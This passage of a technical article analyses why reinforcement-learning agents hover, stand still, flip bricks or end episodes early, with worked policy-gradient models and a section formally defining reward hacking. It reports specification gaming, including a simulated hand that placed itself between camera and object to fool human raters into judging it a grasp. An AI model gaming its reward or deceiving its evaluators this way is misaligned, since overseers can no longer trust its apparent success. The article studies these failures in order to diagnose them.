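With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns a return of about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06. The agent scores more by taking the detour once than by copying the expert exactly, so the problem is in the reward. Kostrikov and colleagues add that an agent that can make very small movements may linger near the states the expert visited.

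One test of the formula used a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. The agent failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations to learn from.

The same formula worked suspiciously well on Hopper, where staying upright matters. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed *D* at 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward and the agent learned nothing from the expert. It still scored about 1,000 points, roughly a third of the expert's score. Hopper's standard survival bonus is 1 point per step, so a robot that only stayed upright for a full episode would score about the same.

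### Ending the episode early

Penalising every step is useful if the agent can end the episode only by succeeding. If it can also end the episode by failing, failing quickly may give it the smallest total penalty. Kostrikov and colleagues report that a reward formula that is never positive leads to collapse in tasks that need a survival bonus.

A third formula, log *D* − log(1 − *D*), can give rewards of either sign but has a similar problem early in training. The discriminator can easily distinguish an untrained agent from the expert, so the agent receives mostly negative rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues say that agents then commonly learn to end the episode early to avoid further penalties, which in a task such as Hopper means falling over. Imitating the expert would earn more, but only once the agent was good at it.

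Their remedy is to treat a finished episode as though the agent had entered a special state and stayed there forever, and to let the discriminator learn a reward for that state. The agent then no longer gains by avoiding a good ending or rushing into a bad one. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* points out a weakness in the remedy from Kostrikov and colleagues. They represent every finished episode by the same special state, even though many tasks can end in either success or failure. A lander that crashed would therefore earn the same reward from then on as one that landed.

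The sign effect also limits how heavily a designer can penalise hovering. With a discount factor of 0.99, a lander that lost more than 1 point per step would lose a discounted total of over 100 points by hovering forever. An agent that could not yet land would then do better to crash immediately and take the 100-point penalty.

### Wrong postures and shortcuts

Some agents learn to move, but in the wrong posture. Irpan showed a HalfCheetah training run in which the robot slid along on its back. According to Colas and colleagues, the agent's reward in HalfCheetah is its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and the episode ends only after 1,000 steps. A robot that flips over can therefore keep earning reward, whereas a Hopper or Walker2d episode ends when the robot falls.

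Humanoid tasks usually end the episode when the robot's torso drops too low. An experiment by Batra and colleagues, which they describe in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, shows how much this rule matters. They removed it while using an algorithm that searches for varied ways of moving, measured by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. They had assumed that no robot could move forward with its feet always off the ground. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air.

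Dharna and colleagues classify this behavior as a gap in the environment's rules. Restoring the height rule would exclude it. It is a failure only if the designer wanted the robot to walk, and Batra and colleagues were deliberately looking for unusual gaits.

An agent learning to stack Lego bricks flipped a brick because the researchers had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on it. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) mentions this briefly in a list of mistakes made while designing the reward, and most retellings simplify the explanation. In the published reward, the agent earns 0.125 when its fingers are near the brick, 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the bricks are stacked.

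Under the published reward, the agent earns a fixed amount once the brick passes 3 centimetres, so it would gain nothing from lifting a flipped brick any higher. Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward as depending on the height of the brick's bottom face, which suggests that a higher face earns more. If so, flipping the brick on the table would be only a local optimum, and the arm should have placed it upside down on top of the other brick.

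Flipping may still have been a local optimum in the full task. An episode lasts 150 steps, so at the published values an agent that flipped the brick could earn at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5 points. Popov and colleagues report that agents which stack reliably earn over 100. One part of the reward was wrong, and if the values were the same when the agent flipped the brick, the agent also settled for flipping when stacking would have earned more.

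Popov and colleagues also describe an agent that kept holding the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it gained the stacking reward. This failure is very similar to that of the lander that hovers above the pad. If a held brick earns 0.25 per step, a stacked one earns 1 and a failed attempt earns nothing afterwards, trying to stack is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 25% of the time. In the most detailed version of the reward, the agent earns up to 0.5 per step for holding the brick close to its destination, which helps guide the arm but raises the threshold to about 50%.

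Popov and colleagues made the whole task easier by starting some episodes partway through it, for example with the brick already in the gripper. When they started episodes along the path of a trained controller, new agents learned to stack from a reward for success alone, so there was no grasping reward to collect by flipping or holding the brick. In tests from 1,000 random starting positions, the trained policy stacked the bricks 95.5% of the time.

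Agents can also exploit rewards based on human judgement. In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one that came closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

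### What a collection of anecdotes can show

Dharna and colleagues' 2026 collection contains 26 anecdotes about the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts by the scientists involved, and the rest come from publications and interviews. The collection mostly leaves out tests that researchers staged to provoke bad behaviour. An older list by Krakovna and colleagues had about 60 examples by April 2020.

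A well-documented anecdote proves that a failure can happen. If it includes the reward, readers can also work out why, as with the Lego brick. But a collection of anecdotes, just like the first-hand accounts of hovering landers, can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody counted the training runs that went as intended and the compilers were looking for surprising stories. The anecdotes therefore can't establish the view of Dharna and colleagues that inventive and even mischievous behaviour is normal for AI agents.

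Controlled experiments give rates only for the tasks that researchers chose. Colas and colleagues picked Mountain Car because its reward is deceptive, so their figure of 22% is weak evidence about control tasks in general.

Retelling can also change the lesson of an example. Krakovna and colleagues write that the CoastRunners agent received a shaping reward for hitting the blocks. In the original account, the researchers used the game's own score and assumed it would reflect finishing the race. Their mistake was therefore to trust an existing score rather than to add a careless bonus.

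The table lists the main cases, with CoastRunners included for comparison.

| Task and source | What earns or loses reward | Behaviour | Type of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous Mountain Car (Colas and colleagues) | +100 at the flag, small penalty for effort | Car stays parked | Training fell short | Explore without using the reward |
| Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid (Mania and colleagues) | Forward speed, survival bonus | Robot stands still | Training fell short | Subtract the bonus during training |
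| Walker2D (Reda and colleagues) | Forward speed, survival bonus of 5 | Robot balances without stepping | Training fell short | Reduce the bonus to 1 |
| Drone racing (Li and colleagues) | Closeness to a gate, in place of a bonus for passing it | Drone hovers near a gate | Probably a faulty reward | Keep the bonus for passing |
| CoastRunners (Dharna and colleagues) | The game's own score | Boat circles in a lagoon | Faulty reward | None reported |
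| Robot arm learning from demonstrations (Kostrikov and colleagues) | Never-negative reward at every step | Arm fails to learn the task | Faulty reward | Learn a value for the end of the episode |
| Robots learning from demonstrations (Kostrikov and colleagues) | Mostly negative rewards early in training | Agent ends the episode early | Faulty reward | Learn a value for the end of the episode |
| HalfCheetah (Irpan) | Forward speed, small penalty for effort | Robot slides on its back | Training fell short | None reported |
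| Humanoid without a height rule (Dharna and colleagues) | Varied ways of moving forward | Robot glides on its hips | Gap in the environment's rules | Restore the height rule |
| Lego stacking, flipped brick (Popov and colleagues) | Height of the wrong point on the brick | Arm flips the brick | Faulty reward, and probably training that fell short | Measure from the correct point |
| Lego stacking, held brick (Popov and colleagues) | Holding the brick, stacking it | Arm never lets go | Probably training that fell short | Start some episodes partway through the task |

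## How does policy-gradient training get stuck in such behaviour?

An agent that hovers, stands still or keeps hold of a brick would often earn more reward by attempting the task, but only once it had become good at it. Policy-gradient training can make the agent stop trying before then. A model with two parameters is enough to show how. Real training adds several other effects, some of which make the agent more likely to stay stuck, while others hardly matter.

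### A lander with two parameters

Suppose a lander has flown down and is hovering above the pad. In each episode it attempts a landing with probability *p*, and an attempt succeeds with probability *q*. With the payoffs worked out earlier for a discount factor of 0.99 (+120 for landing, −100 for crashing, −17 for hovering on), the expected return is

J = p(120q − 100(1 − q)) − 17(1 − p) = p(220q − 83) − 17

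The gradient has two components:

dJ/dp = 220q − 83

dJ/dq = 220p

The first is negative whenever *q* is below 83/220, the 38% threshold found earlier, so training lowers *p* below that threshold. The second is never negative, so training never makes the agent worse at landing. But its size is proportional to *p*, so an agent that has nearly stopped attempting landings gets better at them very slowly.

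If *p* is 0 and *q* is below 0.38, no small change to either raises the return. This is the hovering optimum. A neural network seldom gives an action a probability of exactly 0, however. It produces scores that can take any value, and a function such as the logistic turns them into probabilities: *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and *q* = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ). Training changes the scores *x* and *y*, at the rates

dx/dt = p(1 − p)(220q − 83)

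dy/dt = 220p · q(1 − q)

where *t* is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, the size of each step. Since *p* never quite reaches 0, *y* never stops rising, and the agent must eventually learn to land. The hovering optimum has become a plateau, and what matters is how long the agent spends on it.

### How long the escape takes

An agent might start by attempting a landing in half of its episodes (*p* = 0.5) and succeeding in 10% of those attempts (*q* = 0.1). With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.001, *p* falls to 0.21 over the first 170 or so updates, while *q* rises to 0.38. Both then rise together. After about 300 updates, *p* is back at 0.5 and the agent lands in 80% of its attempts.

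If an agent starts with the same *p* but at first succeeds in only 2% of its attempts, its *p* drops below 1% after about 1,400 updates. After a million updates, it attempts a landing in about one episode in 70,000, and *q* has risen only to 6%. Its return is then almost exactly −17, the return for hovering, and its learning curve is flat. It escapes only after about 340 million updates.

| Initial *q* | Lowest *p* | Updates until *p* is back at 0.5 |
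|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.44 | about 80 |
| 0.10 | 0.21 | about 300 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | about 5,700 |
| 0.03 | 0.00008 | about 710,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.00000016 | about 340 million |

The steepness follows from the equations. Dividing the first rate by the second removes time and leaves

(1 + eˣ) dx = (q − 0.377) / (q²(1 − q)²) dq

While *q* is small, the right-hand side is close to −0.377/q² dq. Integrating this gives a fall in *x* of roughly 0.38/q₀ before *q* reaches the threshold, where q₀ is the initial success rate. This fall divides *p* by about e^(0.38/q₀). Skill grows at a speed proportional to *p*, so the escape takes longer by a similar factor, which is exponential in 1/q₀.

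### What a finite batch leaves out

These figures are for the exact gradient. In practice, the agent estimates the gradient from a batch of episodes, which may contain no landing attempts. With one attempt in 70,000 episodes and 100 episodes in a batch, an attempt occurs about once every 700 batches. If 6% of attempts succeed, a landing occurs once every nearly 12,000 batches. When every episode in a batch is the same hover, every return equals the average, so every advantage is zero and neither parameter changes.

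Training language models by reinforcement learning has the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in such training, calls it advantage collapse. If all the answers sampled for a question fail, or all pass, none has an advantage over the others and the gradient disappears.

Luck also matters early in training when batches are small. An agent with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1 lands in 5% of its episodes, so a batch of ten has a 60% chance of containing no landings. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can therefore diverge within a few updates.

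In the model, an agent learns to land only by attempting it, which makes the model harsher in this respect than the real task. A real lander also learns useful skills while it flies, such as staying upright and descending slowly. This probably keeps most well-tuned agents out of the bottom rows of the table. The tuned PPO agent in Yang's experiments, for example, landed in almost 99% of episodes.

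### Crashes come first

An untrained lander crashes in nearly every episode, so it has plenty of data on crashing long before it has any on landing. Avoiding crashes is also easier to learn than landing. Griesbach and D'Eramo (2024), in *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization*, trained DQN agents on a slightly simplified lander and remark that an agent usually reaches a return of 0 very quickly, "by learning to hover after a few episodes". They mention this only to explain how they scaled their scores and give no counts, but a return of 0 is close to the roughly +10 that a hover near the pad should earn.

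Policy-gradient training can stall when an agent learns to favour a second-best action before it learns to favour the best one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a single choice among three actions, which earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The paper doesn't involve a lander, but the actions can stand for landing, hovering and crashing. An agent that starts by choosing the best action 5% of the time, the second-best 1% and the worst 94% is close to optimal after 100 updates. If the first two figures are swapped, the agent first drifts towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

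With exact gradients, an action's score grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The average reward under the unlucky policy is 0.149, so the best action's score grows at 0.01 × 0.851, or about 0.009, and the second-best action's at 0.05 × 0.751, or about 0.038. The second-best action's score grows over four times as fast because the agent tries that action more often.

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* explains why the agent then stays there. Even when it nearly always chooses the second-best action, an occasional bad action keeps the average reward below 0.9. The second-best action therefore still has a positive advantage, and its score keeps rising at almost full speed, while the best action's score rises slowly because that action is rarely chosen. Without the bad actions, the best action would win easily. For a lander, this means occasional crashes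 keep reinforcing the hover.

### The critic has seen few landings

PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state. Gill's code in *How to Land on the Moon* trains the critic in the usual way, by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the returns in the latest batch. If that batch contains hovers and crashes but no landings, the critic learns nothing about the value of being close to landing.

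This distorts the credit that the agent gives to its actions. The code combines the critic's errors at successive steps into an advantage estimate:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V is the critic's prediction, and λ, which Gill recommends setting to 0.95, controls how much weight the estimate gives to later steps. With that setting and γ = 0.99, each step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.94. Suppose an agent begins its descent and receives the 100-point landing bonus 50 steps later. If the critic's predictions didn't include the landing, the bonus adds only about 5 points to the advantage of descending, compared with 61 points after ordinary discounting.

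A crash 50 steps later has the same small weight, but the critic has been trained on many crashes, so its prediction drops as soon as the lander starts to fall too fast. The agent therefore receives most of the penalty for a bad descent early on, whereas most of the credit for a good one arrives near the end. This imbalance shrinks as the critic gradually learns to predict landings from successful examples, which can't happen while the agent only hovers.

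### Shrinking noise and clipped updates

A policy-gradient agent explores only through the randomness in its policy, usually measured by the policy's *entropy*. Entropy is zero for a policy that always picks the same action and highest for one that picks all actions equally often. Training normally reduces entropy, since the agent learns to favour actions that have worked. *Long-MDR* (2026), on agents doing long research tasks, distinguishes this healthy decline from "premature entropy collapse", in which entropy falls sharply while the agent is still well short of the reward it could reach.

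According to the same paper, a modest loss of randomness in single actions can cause a much larger loss of variety in whole episodes. Suppose a descent requires the right action at each of 50 steps. If the agent picks the right action with probability 0.9 at each step, it completes the descent about once in 190 tries. If the probability is 0.8, it does so about once in 70,000.

*Discrete Action Space as a Prerequisite for GRPO Convergence* (2026) trained a small language model to fly a simulated drone by writing out commands. It used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several sampled answers with one another. Over 252 training steps, the policy settled on a command of zero in every direction. Its entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.03, and it never completed the task. Removing a penalty for jerky movement kept the entropy between 0.20 and 0.33, but the reward still showed no upward trend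 over 64 steps, so the collapse was not the only obstacle.

PPO's clipping may be another cause, because it limits how much the agent can learn from a rare success. Clipping usually sets in once an action's probability has risen by 20% in a round. At that rate, an action with a probability of 0.1% needs about 35 rounds to reach 50%. *What Broke & Why* attributes entropy collapse in language models to this cap.

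For the lander, clipping is probably a minor factor. It limits the change in each action's probability separately, and a descent consists of dozens of actions. If 50 actions each become 20% more probable, the whole sequence becomes about 9,000 times as probable in a single round. Clipping also makes landing attempts decline more slowly, which gives the agent more time to practise.

### The discount factor and Swimmer

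At a discount factor of 0.999, hovering earns a slightly lower return than crashing, so dJ/dp in the two-parameter model becomes 220q + 2, which is positive for every *q*. The agent that started with a 2% success rate now keeps attempting to land, and *q* passes 0.38 after about 400 updates.

Discounting had a more extreme effect in Swimmer, a MuJoCo task in which a three-stick creature must swim forward as fast as it can. Deep reinforcement learning agents barely reached a score of 100 and often got stuck near 40. Evolutionary methods, which compare total scores, easily passed 300, and many papers took the gap as evidence about the strengths of the two approaches. *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer* (Franceschetti, Lacoux et al., 2022) traced the gap to the discount factor.

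The reward at each step is the speed of the creature's neck, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. A creature that throws its tail forward gets a burst of speed at the start, but it can end up stuck in a U shape. Swimming like a snake is slower at first but earns far more reward over the whole episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward at the last step gets only 0.00004 times the weight of the reward at the first. Franceschetti and colleagues show that this makes the initial burst worth more than all the swimming that would follow. When they raised the discount factor to 0.9999, four standard algorithms scored over 300, although two of them were somewhat unstable.

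In *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020), Harb, Schaul and colleagues attributed short-sighted behaviour in Swimmer to discounting. They trained a network to predict a policy's undiscounted return and used its gradient to improve policies. All five of their policies outscored three standard algorithms that used discounting.

The stuck swimmer had therefore found the best policy for the discounted return it was trained on, so a better optimiser would not have helped. The problem is less severe for the lander, because reliable landing still earns more than hovering at a discount factor of 0.99.

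A discount factor close to 1 also causes problems. Pardo and colleagues trained PPO without discounting on a range of MuJoCo tasks, and training often went badly wrong when the agent could not observe the remaining time. In Hopper, the robot learned to stay in place and collect the survival bonus.

### Time limits mistaken for endings

Part of that trouble arises when a program treats a time limit as a termination and so leaves out the rewards that would have followed. Whether this mistake favours passive behaviour depends on whether the omitted rewards are positive or negative.

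A hovering lander has only fuel penalties ahead of it, so a critic that treats the time limit as the end of the task underestimates how many points hovering loses. The error is negligible at a discount factor of 0.99 but large at 0.999, where hovering forever would lose 170 points and the critic would learn an average loss of about 63. With that estimate, trying to land is worthwhile only if the agent succeeds at least about 17% of the time, whereas with the correct figure any attempt is worthwhile. A designer who raises the discount factor to discourage hovering can therefore lose part of the benefit to this coding error.

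For walking robots, which have positive rewards ahead of them, the mistake undervalues staying upright and moving. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper and Walker2d in episodes of 300 steps, then ran the finished policies for up to a million. Agents trained with the correct target did far better than standard PPO. Even when training episodes lasted only 200 steps, a Hopper trained with the correct target could keep hopping for a million steps. Reda and colleagues also saw significant improvements from the correct target, particularly in Ant and HalfCheetah, where robots reach the time limit more often.

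### Plateaus

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) offers the closest published theory to the two-parameter model. It finds that an agent learning several skills at once can stall for long stretches if two conditions hold together. The first is that the agent generates its own training data, so it learns slowly about anything it does badly. The second is interference, which means that the skills share parameters and improving one makes another worse.

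In their smallest example, an agent sees one of two signals and must choose the matching action. Let *u* be the probability that it chooses correctly for one of the signals. Under policy-gradient training, the gradient for that signal contains the factor u(1 − u), which is zero when the agent is always wrong. If a teacher supplied the correct answers, the factor would be 1 − u, and learning would be fastest when the agent was always wrong. The factor q(1 − q) in the lander model has the same origin.

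Interference makes this worse because the agent tends to perfect one skill while the other declines, then has to learn the second from a very low level. Schaul and colleagues ran many simulations from poor starting policies, and in 20% of them progress slowed at some point to a hundred-thousandth or less per unit of training time. With eight skills instead of two, each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. Plateaus disappeared when each skill had its own network, or when the training data came from random actions.

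A lander that uses one network for hovering and landing could suffer from the same interference, but nobody seems to have tested this. Schaul and colleagues proved their results only for simple choice tasks, though they argue that the results extend to deep reinforcement learning. They also point out that many deep agents learn complex tasks without visible plateaus.

### Does more randomness help?

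If agents get stuck because they stop trying things, one response is to reward randomness by adding an entropy bonus to the return. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018), using a five-by-five grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. They computed the gradient exactly, so sampling noise did not affect the results. Without the bonus, about 25% of the random starting policies still ended at the smaller reward, but none did with a bonus that faded during training.

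One study tested why policies get stuck by changing the parameters of trained policies in random directions. Around a policy stuck at the smaller reward, the return was almost flat, and the policies between it and the better solution were worse. With an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the choice of actions, many directions led to improvement.

Ahmed and colleagues found mixed results on walking robots. In Hopper and Walker2d, policies trained with more action noise earned two to eight times the reward of those trained with little. In HalfCheetah, the amount of noise barely affected the final reward. They used five random seeds per setting and claim only a qualitative trend.

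An entropy bonus also changes which policy is best. Mei and colleagues show that for a single choice, the best policy becomes a softmax of the rewards, each divided by the bonus's weight. In their three-action task, with a weight of 0.1, this policy chooses the highest-reward action only 73% of the time.

The bias can even reverse the agent's preference between two situations. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes a task in which the agent first moves to a good or a bad state. In the good state, a narrow tenth of the possible actions earns 1 point and the rest lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1 point. An agent that can act precisely should choose the good state. But with an entropy weight of 1, the good state is worth about −0.6, because the agent has to give up nearly all its randomness there, and the bad state is worth about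 −0.3, because the agent can act as randomly as it likes. Soft actor-critic, which has a built-in entropy bonus, chose the bad state, and PPO chose the good one.

The same happened with a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a path. Soft actor-critic learned the task under simplified physics but always failed under realistic physics, where PPO could succeed. Landing also leaves little room for error near the ground, so a strong entropy bonus might itself keep a lander in the air.

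Randomness alone doesn't direct an agent's search towards better behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), PPO agents adjusted the settings of an evolutionary search program while it ran, and they settled on poor policies too early. An entropy bonus, which rewards more random choices, prevented this but didn't guide the agents enough towards a better policy, and larger bonuses made performance fluctuate without settling.

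### Why convergence theorems don't rescue a run

The guarantee that a softmax policy eventually reaches the global optimum goes back to a 2021 proof by Agarwal and colleagues, according to the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023). Mei and colleagues added a rate. For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall after *t* updates is at most

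1/(c²t)

where *c* is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. If *c* is 0.01, the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 only after a million updates. If *c* is 0.00001, it takes a trillion.

The theorems also rest on conditions that a lander doesn't meet. They require a separate parameter for every action in every state, but a real agent's network shares parameters between states. They assume exact gradients and, for tasks with many states, a learning rate of at most (1 − γ)³/8, which is about 0.0000001 for a discount factor of 0.99. They also require that training episodes can start in any state, including just above the pad, but a lander always starts at the top of the screen. Mei and colleagues show that without this last condition, training can settle permanently on an inferior policy.

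Even when all the conditions hold, learning may take too long to be practical. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) built a task with a chain of states and at most three actions per state. The agent starts with no preference among actions and can begin in any state. The time needed to learn each state is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed for the state two places earlier. If one state took 1,000 updates, the state two places later would take at least about 32,000, and the state two places after that over 5 million. They designed the task to be hard, so it proves that such delays are possible but not that they are common.

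Their result doesn't apply to the *natural* policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how strongly a parameter affects the policy's behaviour. Li, Wei and colleagues note that this method converges quickly in theory and that PPO builds on it. In the two-parameter model, the rescaling removes *p* from the equation for skill, so *y* rises at a constant rate of 220. An agent that starts with a 2% success rate passes the 38% threshold after about 15 updates, and *p* never falls below 0.30.

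But this speed also depends on exact gradients. The method makes up for the rarity of landing attempts by dividing by their frequency, so it has nothing to scale up if a batch contains no attempts.

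## Is hovering a flaw in the reward or a failure of the training?

Gill and Dornala both used the standard LunarLander reward, and both ended up with landers that hovered. Gill described his as gaming the reward system, which implies a flaw in the reward, while Dornala said his had converged to a local minimum, which implies a failure of the training. There is a reasonable case for each view.

### The case against the training

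Under the standard reward, a good landing returns about +230 and a hover near the pad about −40. Landing scores higher, as intended, so an agent that hovers has failed to find the behaviour that scores best.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) argues for judging a reward independently of the algorithm that will optimise it. It advises designers to measure outcomes and let the agent work out how to achieve them. Yang's lander experiments show why this separation is useful. A tuned PPO agent almost always landed, while a DQN agent often failed to. If a reward were bad whenever an agent failed to learn from it, the same reward would be good for PPO and bad for DQN.

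### The case against the reward

A designer usually wants a reward that ranks behaviours correctly and that an agent can learn from. LunarLander's +100 for landing and −100 for crashing would be enough to rank those two outcomes. The points for distance, speed and tilt mainly guide the agent towards a landing. If they lead ordinary agents to hover instead, the designer has done that part of the job badly.

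Two rewards can also have the same best policies but differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) discusses an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is its advantage under the best policy. The best action in any state earns 0 and every worse action earns less than 0. The best policies stay the same, but the agent no longer has to look ahead, because it can take the action with the highest immediate reward.

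Suppose a reward penalized each step by the return it loses relative to the best policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, a lander above the pad would lose about 1.37 points for one more step of hovering, of which 0.17 is for fuel and 1.2 is for delaying a landing worth +120. The standard reward subtracts only the 0.17. A designer could seldom write the first reward, because computing it requires already knowing the best policy. But the comparison shows that a reward can rank policies correctly and still be hard to learn from.

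A designer who tries to stop the hovering by making the lander's reward easier to learn from could replace a correct ranking of behaviours with a wrong one. Knox and colleagues warn that extra rewards for promising behaviour can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and that the designer may not notice. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) similarly objects that such rewards tend to encode how people think a task should be done.

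It is more precise to call hovering a training failure than a reward flaw, because landing earns the most reward. Changing the reward may still be the easiest way to fix it.

Knox and colleagues also recommend checking how much risk a reward encourages. The designer finds the chance of success at which the reward makes a gamble and a safe alternative equally good, then compares it with the chance people would accept. For the lander with a discount factor of 0.99, trying to land beats hovering when the chance of success is above 38%. Anyone flying a real spacecraft with fuel to spare would want a much higher chance, so by that standard the reward encourages too much risk. But it encourages too little for a simulator, where crashes do no damage and the agent needs practice.

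### Comparing the two scores

Comparing the agent's return with that of the intended behaviour separates the two faults. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) calls this the Optimization Verification test and illustrates it with a helicopter that must learn to land with its engine off. Suppose the learned landings are worse than a human pilot's. If they earn at least as much reward as the pilot's, the reward is at fault, and if they earn less, the learning algorithm is. The pilot only has to land better than the learned controller. Ng's lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, add an earlier check of the simulator, which is at fault if the controller flies well in simulation but badly on the real helicopter.

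By this test, hovering is a failure of the training, because a competent landing earns more reward than a hover, with or without discounting.

The test can mislead if the reference policy is poor. A pilot who lands 30% of the time from just above the pad has an expected discounted return of −34, compared with −17 for hovering. That pilot completes the task more often than the hovering agent but gets a lower return, so we would conclude that the reward is flawed. A more skilled pilot would get a higher return than the hovering agent, which would point to a failure of the training instead.

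The diagnosis also depends on which return the designer compares. In Swimmer, a designer who compared total rewards would blame the algorithm, even though it had found the best policy for the discounted return it was trained on.

The test also doesn't prove that a reward is safe. Suppose an agent in CoastRunners drove its boat so badly that it scored less than one that finished the race. The test would correctly identify a training failure, but with better training the agent would learn to circle in the lagoon, which scores more than finishing the race.

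### How a survival bonus turns one fault into the other

Suppose a designer adds a survival bonus of *b* points for every step the lander stays in the air. A lander above the pad with 900 steps left can earn 900*b* by hovering, minus about 155 for fuel, or about 120 by landing reliably. Without discounting, hovering is better if

900*b* − 155 > 120

which means that *b* must exceed about 0.31. With a discount factor of 0.99, the condition is

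(*b* − 0.17)/(1 − 0.99) > 120

and *b* must exceed about 1.37. This is the same 1.37 as before, because the bonus has to make up for both the fuel and the delay to the landing.

Below these values, landing earns the most reward, and an agent that hovers is stuck on a worse policy. Above them, hovering is the best policy, and better training would only make the agent hover more reliably. As *b* rises, the success rate the agent needs before trying to land is worthwhile gradually increases, until hovering earns more than even a guaranteed landing.

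| Bonus per step | Success rate needed, discount factor 0.99 | Success rate needed, no discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | any |
| 0.1 | 42% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 60% | landing never pays |
| 1.0 | 83% | landing never pays |
| 1.4 | landing never pays | landing never pays |

When the bonus is between 0.31 and 1.37, whether hovering is a flaw in the reward or a failure of the training depends on whether the return is total or discounted. With a bonus of 0.5, 900 steps of hovering earn about 295 points in total, compared with 120 for landing. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering earns only about 33. An agent trained with that discount factor that hovers is therefore stuck with a policy that is worse than landing under the discounted return, even though it gets a higher total score than an agent that lands.

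These figures leave out the time a landing takes. If the descent lasts 50 steps and the lander also collects the bonus during it, the crossover rises to about 0.32 without discounting and about 1.6 with discounting.

A survival bonus can encourage a lander to hover, because landing ends the episode and the lander stops collecting the bonus. The bonus could not have this effect in Walker2D, where a walking robot collects it just as a standing one does.

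### A lander that is supposed to hover

Li and Maulik (2026), in *SALSA-RL*, wanted a lander that hovers. They were testing a method for analysing how steadily a trained controller acts, and they rewrote the LunarLander reward for one of their experiments:

- The lander earns 0.2 points for every step it survives.
- It loses 300 points for crashing, leaving the area or touching the ground at all.
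- It earns nothing for a landing or for leg contact.
- The distance term draws it towards a point 0.2 units above the pad.
- The fuel penalty stays the same.

Hovering now earns about 0.03 points per step after the fuel penalty, or about 28 points over 1,000 steps. A gentle touchdown in the middle of the pad loses 300 points.

The survival bonus contributes little to this reversal. If Li and Maulik had only added 0.2 points per step to the standard reward, landing would still have been better than hovering for a skilled agent, with or without discounting. Hovering became the best policy because they removed the landing bonus and penalised any contact with the ground.

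According to the paper, its changes prevent early convergence to "local reward maxima dominated by landing or crashing". Here, an agent might get stuck landing. The same flight can therefore be a success or a failure depending on the intended task, and an observer can't infer that task from the flight alone.

The learning method could teach the lander either to land or to hover. With the standard reward, it averaged between 243 and 268 points depending on the network, which is in the range of a good landing. When hovering was the goal, the lander still crashed in one of the four flights shown.

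### Hackable pairs of rewards

Researchers have tried to define reward hacking mathematically by comparing the proxy reward with a *true reward*, which measures what the designer wants. For the lander, a simple true reward is 1 for a landing and 0 for anything else, so its expected total is the success rate.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start from pairs of policies. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

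J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are *unhackable* if no switch from one policy to another raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values all three equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores more than cleaning the other two rooms, so the rewards are hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, cleaning one room never scores more than cleaning two, so the rewards are unhackable.

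The main theorems apply to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current step.

- **All policies.** If the set includes every policy, random ones among them, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same return. The same holds for any set that contains a policy together with all its close neighbours, so considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help.
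- **Finite sets.** If the set is finite and at least two of its policies visit states or choose actions with different frequencies, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither equivalent to the true reward nor the same for every policy.
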